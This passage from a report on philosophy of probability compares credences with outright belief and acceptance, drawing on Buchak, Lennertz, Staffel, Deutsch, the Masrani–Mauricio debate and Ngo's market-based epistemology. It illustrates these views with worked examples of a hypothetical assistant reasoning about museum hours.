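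A designer could avoid it by attaching the evidence to each entry, as in "on the evidence up to Tuesday, the probability is 0.8". For Buchanan and Dogramaci, that would be a different belief from a credence, because a credence isn't about any particular evidence. They compare this to a child who believes that it is noon but has no belief about time zones, even though the time zone affects whether the child is right.

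Buchanan and Dogramaci need this distinction to answer Schwarz's objection. Someone might bet heavily on a horse and feel confident that it will win, but admit that the evidence is against it. That person may be irrational, but the description makes sense, so having a high credence can't just mean believing that one's evidence makes the claim probable. Buchanan and Dogramaci answer that the gambler has two beliefs, that the horse will probably win and that it probably won't on the evidence. Schwarz replies that the first belief no longer describes the world, and that we may be able to understand it only as a credence, in which case credence hasn't been reduced to belief.

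He also objects that if only beliefs about probability guide action, all other beliefs are idle. This seems right for the assistant, which has no use for the entry "the museum opens on Mondays" if it makes every booking by consulting "the probability is 0.8".

### A probability that nobody believes

*Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz 2025) defends a version of the belief-first view against the inscrutable-evidence argument. In its example, which builds on one by Konek, Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. Arithmetic determines the digit, so her evidence settles whether the package has arrived, and she knows that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1. But she hasn't done the calculation, and since the digit could be 1, 3, 7 or 9 for all she knows, she has a credence of 0.5 that the package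 has arrived. That credence can't be a belief that the evidential probability is 0.5, because she is certain that it isn't.

(The digit is 1. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, and the exponent leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the power ends in 2.)

Lennertz answers that Amy accepts the probability of 0.5 without believing it. Acceptance, a notion he takes from Bratman, need not aim at the truth as belief does, and people can choose what to accept for practical reasons. In his example, Zelda is working out a restaurant tip by her own elaborate method. Her calculations keep alternating between $45 and $55, and her parking meter is running out. She accepts that the tip is $50 and asks each of the five diners for $10, though she knows that $50 is wrong. In the same way, Amy can accept a probability of 0.5 to decide whether to take a bet at even odds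 or ask a neighbour to look on the porch.

Lennertz leaves open whether Amy's acceptance is itself a credence. If credences are whatever guides a person's bets and choices, her acceptance is one. If they must also be attempts to represent the truth, Amy only acts as if she had a credence of 0.5.

Buchanan and Dogramaci prefer another reply. They describe a meteorologist whose data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but who has taken a drug that keeps her from reading the data correctly. Her total evidence includes the drug's effect, so one half may be the right probability. This reply works less well for Amy, whose total evidence still entails the digit. Lennertz's reply fits her case better, and it suits an accept-and-revise reasoner, which only has to accept the statement.

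### When an accepted probability is calibrated

Amy's case also shows that an accepted probability can be calibrated without being true. If she accepts "50%" for many packages of this kind and half of them have arrived, she is perfectly calibrated, even though each of her statements is false as a claim about evidential probability. The same can be true of the earlier System B, which gave all its answers a confidence of 0.75. If the evidence supported half of the answers to degree 0.9 and the other half to degree 0.6, then 0.75 was the wrong evidential probability for every answer.

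Buchanan and Dogramaci's theory widens the gap. They hold that we should judge other people's probability statements by our own present evidence. By the time an evaluator grades "the probability that the museum opens is 0.8", she knows whether it opened, so on her evidence the probability is 1 or 0 and the statement is false either way. The test for calibrated acceptance counts how many accepted claims are true, so it would count every probability statement short of certainty as false. To grade such statements, the evaluator has to use the stated number and measure calibration as she would for a graded reasoner.

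One can still tie a single credence to truth and falsehood. Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, holds that a credence is accurate insofar as it licenses true guesses, though it can't itself be true or false. She considers forced choices between two claims, in which a person should guess the one they think more likely. She counts only the choices where exactly one claim is true. For example, someone might have to choose between "the museum opens on Mondays" and "this ball is red", where the ball comes from an urn with 70 red balls out of 100. A person with a credence of 0.8 in the museum claim guesses that the museum opens on Mondays, while a person with a credence of 0.6 guesses that the ball is red. If the museum does open on Mondays and the ball isn't red, only the first guess is true.

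Repeating this choice with different urns leads back to the Brier score. Let the share of red balls, t, range evenly from 0 to 1. If the museum is open, a person with credence q guesses falsely when t is above q and the ball is not red, which has probability 1 − t. If the museum is shut, the person guesses falsely when t is below q and the ball is red, which has probability t. These are the same threshold losses that add up to half the Brier score, so of two accepted probabilities, the one with the better Brier score leads to fewer false guesses across these urns.

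### Statistics and witnesses

Buchak argues in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* that no rule about credences can determine what a rational person believes. She compares two traffic accidents. In one, a blue bus hits a car at night, and the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the blue buses in the city. In the other, a green bus hits a car. Two companies each run half of the green buses, and an eyewitness who is right 75% of the time says the bus belonged to the Green Bus Company.

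The credence that the named company was responsible should be 0.8 in the Blue Bus case and 0.75 in the Green Bus case. Yet most courts would refuse to find against the Blue Bus Company on the statistic alone, while Buchak expects the plaintiff to win against the Green Bus Company. She thinks reasonable people would likewise believe that the Green Bus Company was responsible but not that the Blue Bus Company was. If so, a lower credence can support a belief when a higher one doesn't. Raising the threshold for belief when the stakes are high doesn't explain the difference, because the stakes are the same in both cases.

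To make the credences equal, let the witness be right 80% of the time. The credence in the green case is then

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

A defender of credences might suggest that a credence based on statistics is less resilient, meaning that new evidence would shift it more. Buchak tests this by adding a new, independent witness, who is right 75% of the time and names the other company. The odds then go from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, and the credence falls from 0.8 to 0.57. The fall is the same in both cases if the starting credences are equal, so resilience doesn't distinguish them.

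The cases do differ in what caused the evidence. If the bus had belonged to the other company, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company would still run 80% of the blue buses. A person with credences about what would have happened otherwise could use them to tell the cases apart. Buchak doubts that a rational person needs such credences, and remarks that including them would make credences much more complex than people usually suppose. An assistant that records where each claim came from would have some of this information anyway, so it could treat statistics and testimony differently without a second kind of attitude.

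Calibration does not support the courts' pattern. Suppose there are 100 accidents of each kind, with a credence of 0.8 in every claim and an acceptance threshold of 0.75. Accepting a true claim gains 0.25, and accepting a false one loses 0.75. A reasoner that accepts the witnesses' claims and withholds judgement on the statistical ones is right in 80 of the 100 cases it accepts, but 80 of the 100 statistical claims are also true. Accepting those as well would have added 80 × 0.25 − 20 × 0.75 = 5 to its score.

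Buchak separates the cases by appealing to blame. Suppose someone steals your phone while only Jake and Barbara are in the room, and you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake did it should be 10/11, about 0.91, and if you had to bet, you should bet on him. But if you accused him, he could fairly protest that you have no evidence about him in particular. If men and women were equally likely to steal and a 90% reliable witness had seen him take it, you could believe he did it, even though your credence would be slightly lower. Buchak concludes that our practice of holding people responsible requires belief, which credence can't replace. Even if she is right, this kind of belief has a purpose other than calibration.

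### Two independent attitudes

Jackson, in *On the Independence of Belief and Credence*, explores how far the two attitudes can come apart if neither reduces to the other. In one of her cases, which she takes from Martin Smith, a witness who is right 85% of the time says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, and you believe it. You then learn that the company ran only 5% of the buses in that part of town that day. The probability that the witness is right is now

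0.05 × 0.85 / (0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.23

Smith thinks you may rationally keep your belief, because you still have good testimony and have learned only a statistic. Jackson presents this as a plausible case of rational belief with low credence, though she does not fully defend it. For a calibrated reasoner, keeping the belief is a serious mistake, because it would be false in 77 of 100 such cases.

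Her psychological cases are harder to dispute, because people do get into the states they describe, rationally or not. Jim is jealous and can't stop believing that his partner is unfaithful, although he admits this is very unlikely. Jackson argues that dualism explains this best, since Jim's belief doesn't follow his credence. A possible answer comes from Dorst's treatment of irrational people. He suggests modelling someone who seems to think both that a street runs north–south and that it runs east–west as having two separate systems of credences, which guide that person at different times. One could describe Jim the same way, as confident of the affair in some moods and not in others.

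Dualists also have to answer Mark Kaplan's argument, which Jackson calls the Bayesian challenge. The challenge is that beliefs are redundant if they support the same actions as credences, and that we should follow the credences if the two support different actions. Buchak answers that we need beliefs for blame. A more common answer is that beliefs save effort.

### Shorter reasoning

Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* gives the example of someone who wants to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match but can't remember where the match is.

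| City | Credence that the match is there | Probability of rain there |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.48 | 0.7 |
| Boston | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| Los Angeles | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The full calculation puts the probability of rain at 0.336 + 0.432 + 0.004 = 0.772. Someone who simply believes that the match is in New York or Boston can average 0.7 and 0.9 to get 0.8. If 0.772 is the right credence, using 0.8 raises the expected Brier penalty by only 0.028², or about 0.0008. This shortcut saves little effort with three cities, but real problems can have thousands of unlikely possibilities.

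Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, argue that limited reasoners must simplify their decisions by ignoring some possibilities. A man choosing between two trains compares the fares and the risk of a late fee, and ignores the chance that somebody will rob him on the way. He can't first work out whether each possibility is safe to ignore, because that calculation would need its own simplifications, and so on without end. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must have automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain claims as true, and they identify belief with a disposition of this kind, which applies by default but which other considerations can override.

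Bratman's acceptance has the same effect on planning. It determines what a person takes for granted while deliberating, leaving few enough questions to answer. In software, the distinction between acceptance and belief hardly matters, since both amount to a rule about which claims the program treats as true. Acceptance also closes a question, as belief does in Levi's model of inquiry. An assistant that never closed a question might recheck the museum's hours before every walk.

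The shortcut can produce incoherent credences. Suppose the tennis fan raises New York and Boston to 0.5 each, then remembers Los Angeles and restores its 0.04 without lowering the others. The three credences sum to 1.04. To stay coherent, she would have to readjust all her credences whenever she started or stopped ignoring a possibility. Staffel thinks people don't do this because it takes too much computation, and concludes that they accept some incoherence to keep their reasoning simple. *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* proposes a more manageable method in response, in which some outright beliefs are about which claims influence which others.

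### When the stakes rise

A reasoner may also keep relying on a settled claim after the stakes have changed. Ross and Schroeder describe Sarah, whose housemate has told her that the right-hand sandwich in the fridge is almond butter and the left-hand one is peanut butter. She can't tell them apart by looking. If a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah can hand over the one on the right. If her nephew asks, and he could die from eating peanuts, she should give him a tuna sandwich instead. Her evidence is the same in both cases. On Ross and Schroeder's account, the danger overrides her disposition to treat what she was told as true, provided she notices it.

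The weak point is noticing when an ignored possibility matters. Staffel observes that a reasoner can't decide which possibilities to ignore by calculating expected payoffs each time, because that would defeat the purpose of ignoring them. Some simpler signal, such as a mention of an allergy, has to prompt the reasoner to reconsider, and such a signal will sometimes fail. Suppose the tennis fan, still taking it for granted that the match is in New York or Boston, considers a purchase that gains 1 if she is right and loses 100 if the match is in Los Angeles. Treating her belief as true, she expects to gain 1. With her original credences, she would expect to lose 0.04 × 100 − 0.96 × 1 = 3.04. The simplification barely affected her estimate of the chance of rain, but here it leads her to make a bad purchase.

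A reasoner that keeps its credences in the background can recover from this more easily than one that has discarded them. Suppose the assistant accepted the museum claim at a credence of 0.8 in order to suggest walks, and someone then asks it to charter a non-refundable coach. If it still has the 0.8, it can work out that the risk is too high and decline. If it has only the entry on its list, it can't judge whether the claim is safe enough, even when clearly warned about the stakes, and it has to telephone the museum or take the risk.

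## The case for reasoning without credences

Critical rationalists think an assistant doesn't need a credence, such as 0.8, to judge whether to charter a coach, so they reject the objection that it can't decide without one. They extend Karl Popper's account of science, in which scientists propose conjectures and try to refute them, to reasoning and decisions in general. Some of their arguments are about the aim of science and others are about how to make decisions, so a reply to one may not answer another.

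### Bold theories are improbable

Popper's best-known argument runs as follows:

1. Science seeks theories that rule out a great deal, because these run the greatest risk of failing a test.
2. The more a theory rules out, the less probable it is. "The museum closes on Mondays" can't be more probable than "the museum closes on Mondays or Tuesdays".
3. A reasoner who wanted only high probability would therefore prefer the vaguer claim, and would do best by asserting nothing that could be false.

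It follows that high probability can't be the aim of science, but a reasoner can still use credences in pursuit of another aim. Levi's inquirer, for example, weighs information against the risk of error. Suppose there are eight possible answers about the museum's closing day. The assistant gains one point for each answer that a true claim rules out, and loses one for each answer that a false claim rules out. With a credence of 0.8 in "Monday", the assistant expects 7 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.2 points from asserting that answer. With 0.95 in "Monday or Tuesday", it expects 6 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 5.4. A claim that allows all eight answers is certain to be true but gains nothing. The assistant needs its credences to choose between these claims, even though it isn't maximising probability.

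*Evidence and Elimination* (Costa 2025) argues that Bayes' rule favours bold theories when their predictions succeed. Suppose an experiment has 100 possible results. A vague theory gives each a probability of 0.01, while a bold theory gives one of them 0.9. A reasoner starts with a credence of 0.01 in the bold theory and 0.99 in the vague one. If the result the bold theory predicted occurs, the credence in that theory rises to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 0.48. After a second success, it is about 0.99. A theory with adjustable parameters averages its predictions over all their possible values, so one that fits the data only after fine-tuning gains less credence.

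Costa reinterprets Popper's refutations as eliminations of this kind. When Uranus deviated from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Adding this planet made the observations much more probable under Newton's theory, and astronomers then found Neptune. When Mercury also deviated, they proposed another unseen planet, but observations nearly ruled out a planet inside Mercury's orbit. General relativity made Mercury's motion highly probable without adjustable parameters, and credence in Newton's theory collapsed. This reconstruction works well for choosing between the two theories, but nobody could have compared them before Einstein developed general relativity.

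### Explanations and their negations

The physicist David Deutsch objects to giving explanatory theories credences at all. His *Simple refutation of the ‘Bayesian’ philosophy of science* uses the example of the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun. If the theory has an amount q of whatever science tries to maximise, and that quantity is a probability, then the theory's negation has 1 − q. But Deutsch argues that the negation, "nuclear fusion does not power the sun", should have none of the quantity because it explains nothing, so the quantity can't be a probability.

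Deutsch adds that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other. The probability that both are true is therefore zero, yet having both is better than having nothing. He also expects physicists to replace all their best fundamental theories eventually. If so, the negations of those theories are true, but the theories themselves contain our deepest knowledge of physics. He concludes that the aim of science is explanatory power.

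This is a good argument that explanatory power is not a probability. A Bayesian can agree and still want a credence that fusion powers the sun. The negation of that claim covers rival explanations, such as chemical burning and gravitational collapse, and someone deciding whether to pay for a test needs to know how seriously to take them. A Bayesian can also assign a credence of zero to relativity being exactly true and a credence close to 1 to its predictions for satellite clocks being accurate enough for navigation.

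Physicists rely on predictions, so Deutsch needs a substitute for credences in them. *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory* (Deutsch 2016) defines one without using probability. A theory leads us to expect a result if any other result would make the theory problematic, for instance by leaving it unable to account for what it is supposed to explain. A problem refutes the theory only when a good rival explains the same things, and successful predictions never support it. Deutsch also denies that scientists accept theories, beyond conjecturing them, so in this report's terms his scientists accept a theory's predictions but not the theory itself.

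Like a list of accepted claims, this kind of expectation does not come in degrees. An engineer would expect a valve to open whether it fails once in a hundred times or once in ten thousand, so this expectation alone would not help the engineer choose between two such valves.

### One number for each claim

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, attacks the number itself. Many Bayesians describe the laws of probability as binding on every rational thinker. Masrani's *The Credence Assumption* traces this idea to Cox's theorem, which shows that degrees of belief must behave like probabilities if three assumptions hold:

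- A real number represents the strength of each belief.
- The strength of belief in a claim determines the strength of belief in its negation.
- The strength of belief in "P and Q" depends only on the strength of belief in Q and in P given Q.

Masrani calls the first of these the credence assumption and does not make it. No law of nature requires the assumption, and it makes any two claims comparable. A person must then consider the museum's opening on Monday more likely, less likely or exactly as likely as a change of government next year.

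He is right that a reasoner may refuse. But he is wrong to think that the betting arguments for coherence depend on Cox's theorem. Ramsey gave a betting argument in 1926, twenty years before Cox published. The sure loss described earlier comes from betting too generously on both a claim and its negation, so a reasoner can suffer it without having any number in mind.

A reasoner that doesn't assign a single probability to each claim can avoid sure losses by buying fewer bets. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if the museum opens on Monday and another pays $1 if it does not. A reasoner with no settled view might pay at most 30 cents for either ticket, and no combination of these purchases is certain to lose. But if each ticket is offered separately at 40 cents, the reasoner declines both, although the pair would cost 80 cents and pay $1. Declining both sides also hurts calibration. If the reasoner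 treats many claims this way, then at a threshold of 0.4 it withholds both the claims and their negations. At least half of one group must be true, but calibrated acceptance allows at most 40% of withheld claims to be true. This problem need not arise at thresholds of 0.5 and above, which are the ones people usually have in mind when they talk about accepting a claim.

Masrani also argues from paradoxes that trouble Bayesians, such as the St Petersburg game, whose expected payoff is infinite. Many of these concern payoffs or preferences, so they count more against maximising expected payoff than against having credences. In another argument, he imagines a flawless machine that whispers instructions in your ear every ten seconds, and claims that a perfect decision rule would end criticism. But someone who states a credence doesn't claim it is perfect, and an evaluator can criticise a series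 of credences by checking how often the claims were true.

### Deciding by criticism

In 2020 Masrani debated these questions in seven letters with Mauricio, a student of political science, economics and philosophy. In *Response to 'Philosophy of Probability II'*, Mauricio doubts that anyone can make decisions without relying on credences. In his view, you decide whether to pack an umbrella based on how confident you are that it will rain and your wish to stay dry.

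Masrani answers in *Probabilities Without Measurements* that choosing by expected payoff leads to a regress. To choose a breakfast drink this way, you must first decide which drinks and consequences to consider, how probable each consequence is and how much you value it. If you made those decisions by expected payoff too, you would never get started. Mauricio replies in *Human Decision Making* that people don't decide on their first credences, because the brain forms them automatically. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani grants that this would stop the regress. He also admits that his own method leads to a regress, since every criticism can itself be criticized.

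His method has four steps:

1. Invent several possible actions, with reasons for thinking that each would turn out well.
2. Criticise them, and ask other people to do the same.
3. Repeat both steps, for longer if the decision is more important.
4. Choose the action that best survives, and continue if there is more than one.

The method is strongest where a decision needs new options, because people can compare expected payoffs only for options they have already thought of. When a friend asked Masrani whether to quit his job, they looked for alternatives, such as part-time work or a leave of absence, instead of comparing the expected payoffs of staying and leaving.

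Mauricio's most serious objection is that acting on the best explanation alone would be reckless if the second-best implies serious danger. Masrani replies that explanations can't be averaged, or physicists could simply average quantum theory and relativity. But a Bayesian averages an action's payoffs under the different explanations, not the explanations themselves. Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.7 that the museum's door is locked for a public holiday and 0.3 that the museum now closes on Mondays. Booking a coach for next Monday gains 1 in the first case and loses 9 in the second, so the assistant expects to lose 2.

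Masrani could reach the same verdict by treating a change of hours as a criticism of the booking. But someone could object that the museum might burn down tonight, so the assistant has to judge which possibilities are likely enough to matter. The threshold argument implies that if it makes these judgements consistently as the stakes vary, the point at which it stops booking amounts to a credence. A critical rationalist can answer that higher stakes prompt new criticisms, so the judgements need not be consistent. In that case the assistant may have no credence, but we also have no reason to expect it to be well calibrated at every level of risk.

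Vaden and Mauricio ended their debate defending different things. *Closing thoughts (Vaden)* recommends criticism because it works in practice, and disclaims any interest in an ideal of rational choice. *Closing thoughts (Mauricio)* keeps expected payoff as an ideal that is useful for catching bad arguments about risk, even when nobody can calculate it.

### What a forecaster's record measures

Masrani worries mainly about probabilities that no measurement supports. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who starts from a roughly 50% chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines another expert replying that the chance is 0.00001%. He thinks nobody has learned anything from this exchange, because neither expert has given an argument.

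Mauricio pointed to forecasting tournaments, in which people gave probabilities for unprecedented events and did better than chance. Masrani answered that such a record describes the forecaster, not the future. He cited the blogger Scott Alexander's predictions for 2019 as evidence.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| 60% | 22 | 15 | 68% |
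| 70% | 17 | 12 | 71% |
| 80% | 37 | 31 | 84% |
| 90% | 17 | 16 | 94% |
| 95% | 5 | 5 | 100% |

According to Masrani, a pub quiz would have taught us the same thing about Alexander without the year's wait. That may be true of his calibration, but the table also shows that he could tell safer predictions from riskier ones. He was right on 52 of the 59 predictions he made with at least 80% confidence (88%), and on 34 of the other 50 (68%). His Brier score is 0.158. Giving every prediction his overall success rate of 79%, which nobody knew in advance, would have scored worse, at 0.166. Someone relying on a few of these predictions would therefore have gained from seeing his confidence levels, whether or not single events have objective probabilities.

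A record on one kind of question may not carry over to another, as Moon found when a conversion fitted on trivia failed on more obscure subjects. For long-range forecasts, this supports Masrani's position. A few days after his second letter, Mauricio added a correction saying that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the tournaments' best-known team, had found that the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance at about five years ahead. Mauricio came to think that credences mean little when data are scarce and experts influence one another, and that one should then stay close to equal weights. But equal weights depend on how one counts the possibilities. "Monday" gets 1/2 if the alternatives are "Monday" and "not Monday", but 1/8 if they are the eight possible answers about the closing day.

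Masrani also uses Popper's argument, from *The Poverty of Historicism*, that nobody can predict the course of history because it depends on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Masrani extends this to probabilities. When Mauricio questioned that step, Masrani limited it to events that depend on future knowledge, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI, and exempted comets and volcanoes. Even so, one can sometimes forecast a discovery without knowing its content. A drug company can't know today what its next trial will reveal, but it can count how often similar trials have succeeded. This method isn't available for a discovery with no precedent.

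### Degrees of truth

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) rejects the assumption, shared throughout the debate so far, that the claims we reason about are simply true or false. If he says there is a grocery store 500 metres from his house, this is probably true as an approximation and false as an exact measurement. Rewording a claim in a logically equivalent way can also change how true it seems. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, but it sounds absurd to say that every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre, because the Earth has mountains.

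Ngo concludes that we should assess whole models, such as the spherical model of the Earth, by how close they are to the truth. Statements about what holds inside a model can be exactly true, but the model itself fits the world more or less closely. He keeps Bayesian reasoning for simple cases, where we already have a complete list of hypotheses and exactly one is true.

In the discussion of *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the researcher John Wentworth replied that degrees of truth obscure what we want to know. In the grocery store example, that is the size of the error in metres. He added that when words have several meanings, a Bayesian can treat the intended meaning as another unknown. Ngo objected that there may be no intended meaning to discover. For example, a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years may never have considered whether people who have uploaded their minds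 to computers would count as human. Wentworth answered that a Bayesian can remain uncertain about the meaning even after learning every physical fact about the friend. He compared this to the temperature of a gas, which in a standard model stays slightly uncertain even if one knows the velocity of every particle.

Wentworth's treatment must be applied carefully to the sphere example. A reasoner who has a credence of 0.9 that the Earth is a sphere, and is certain that all points on a sphere are equally far from its centre, must give at least 0.9 to the absurd claim that all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its centre. The problem goes away if "sphere" keeps one meaning throughout the argument. The Earth's radius is about 6,357 km at the poles and 6,378 km at the equator, so if "sphere" allows a difference of half a per cent, then so does "equally far", and both claims about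 the Earth are true. If "sphere" allows no difference, both are false.

Abram Demski, another researcher, defended degrees of truth on different grounds. Calling the sentence "this sentence is false" either true or false leads to a contradiction. If truth comes in degrees and negation turns v into 1 − v, the sentence can have the value 1/2. But Demski objected to shifting the focus from claims to models, because a computer program or a set of equations is itself made of statements. Ngo replied that he accepts statements about models and doubts only that simple statements describe complex parts of reality well. He admitted some tension, since a good model lets us say that a real quantity is approximately equal to one of the model's variables.

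Vague claims are still a problem for calibration. An evaluator can't mark "the store is 500 metres away" as true or false without a tolerance, and choosing the tolerance afterwards lets the evaluator make the speaker look as good or as bad as they like. The evaluator could replace the outcome in the Brier formula with a degree of truth. But the best report would then be the expected degree of truth, so 0.5 could mean either that the claim is certainly half true or that it has an even chance of being wholly true. Accepting claims outright doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide which accepted claims were correct.

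### When every hypothesis is wrong

Ngo also complains that Bayesians have little to say about inventing hypotheses. One bit of evidence rules out half the possibilities. He remarks that if everyone with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit about quantum gravity, they would have solved the problem many times over. Most of their work goes into constructing theories worth testing.

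A missing hypothesis can ruin calibration. Suppose an assistant considers only two hypotheses: that a museum normally opens on Mondays, and that it normally closes. Under the first, the probability that it opens on any given Monday is 0.95, and under the second it is 0.05. In fact, the museum opens every other Monday. The assistant starts with even odds between the hypotheses, so it gives "open" a probability of 0.5, and the museum opens. Its credence in the first hypothesis rises to 0.95, so the next week it gives "open" 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, but the museum is closed. That returns the assistant to even odds, and the cycle repeats. Although it applies Bayes' rule correctly, every second week it is about 90% confident that the museum will open when it is closed.

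The assistant can partly protect itself by reserving some credence for "something else". Suppose this hypothesis starts at 0.04, with 0.48 for each of the other two, and gives "open" a probability of 0.5 each week. Its credence rises to 0.18 after two weeks, 0.54 after four and 0.86 after six. The assistant then knows that its ideas are probably wrong, but not what to replace them with. Somebody also had to choose the 0.5, because no prediction follows from "something else" alone.

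Ngo's sequel, *Towards a formal scientific epistemology* (2026), draws on Garrabrant induction for a better model of science. Garrabrant induction is a method for estimating the probability of mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It works like a betting market in which the traders are computer programs that enter one after another with some starting wealth. They buy and sell tickets that pay out if a statement turns out to be provable, and the price of a ticket is the system's credence in the statement. Traders who profit gain more influence over prices. Ngo suggests running a similar market on observations.

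Traders resemble scientific theories in ways that Bayesian hypotheses do not. New ones can enter at any time, several can be useful at once, and none has to predict everything. A commenter gives the example of the conservation of energy, which doesn't predict how fast tritium decays. In the museum example, a trader could specialise in the rule "the opposite of last week". At the assistant's prices, it would buy tickets at 0.5 before each open Monday, gaining 0.5 per ticket, and sell them at 0.905 before each closed one, gaining 0.905 per ticket. As it grew richer, its trades would push the prices towards the truth, even if no trader had a complete theory of museums.

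Ngo lists several problems he has not solved. One is evidence that predates the theory. A trader earns nothing from past events, but astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for over fifty years when Einstein explained it, and they rightly counted it in his favour. Scientists give such evidence less weight than new predictions, since people can fit a theory to what they already know. They also let a corrected theory keep most of its predecessor's credit, whereas a new trader starts afresh.

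Wealth also doesn't measure closeness to the truth. If a rich trader divides its money equally among ten nearly identical copies, each copy is as close to the truth as the original but has a tenth of the wealth. The method also runs through every program that finishes within a certain kind of time limit. In 2024 Ngo dismissed a Bayesian scheme that enumerates all computable models as too remote from anything a realistic agent can do, and much the same objection applies here.

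His proposal also keeps more of the graded design than the title of his first essay suggests. The traders have no credences attached to them, but the market assigns a credence to every statement it prices, and an evaluator can test those prices for calibration like any other forecasts.
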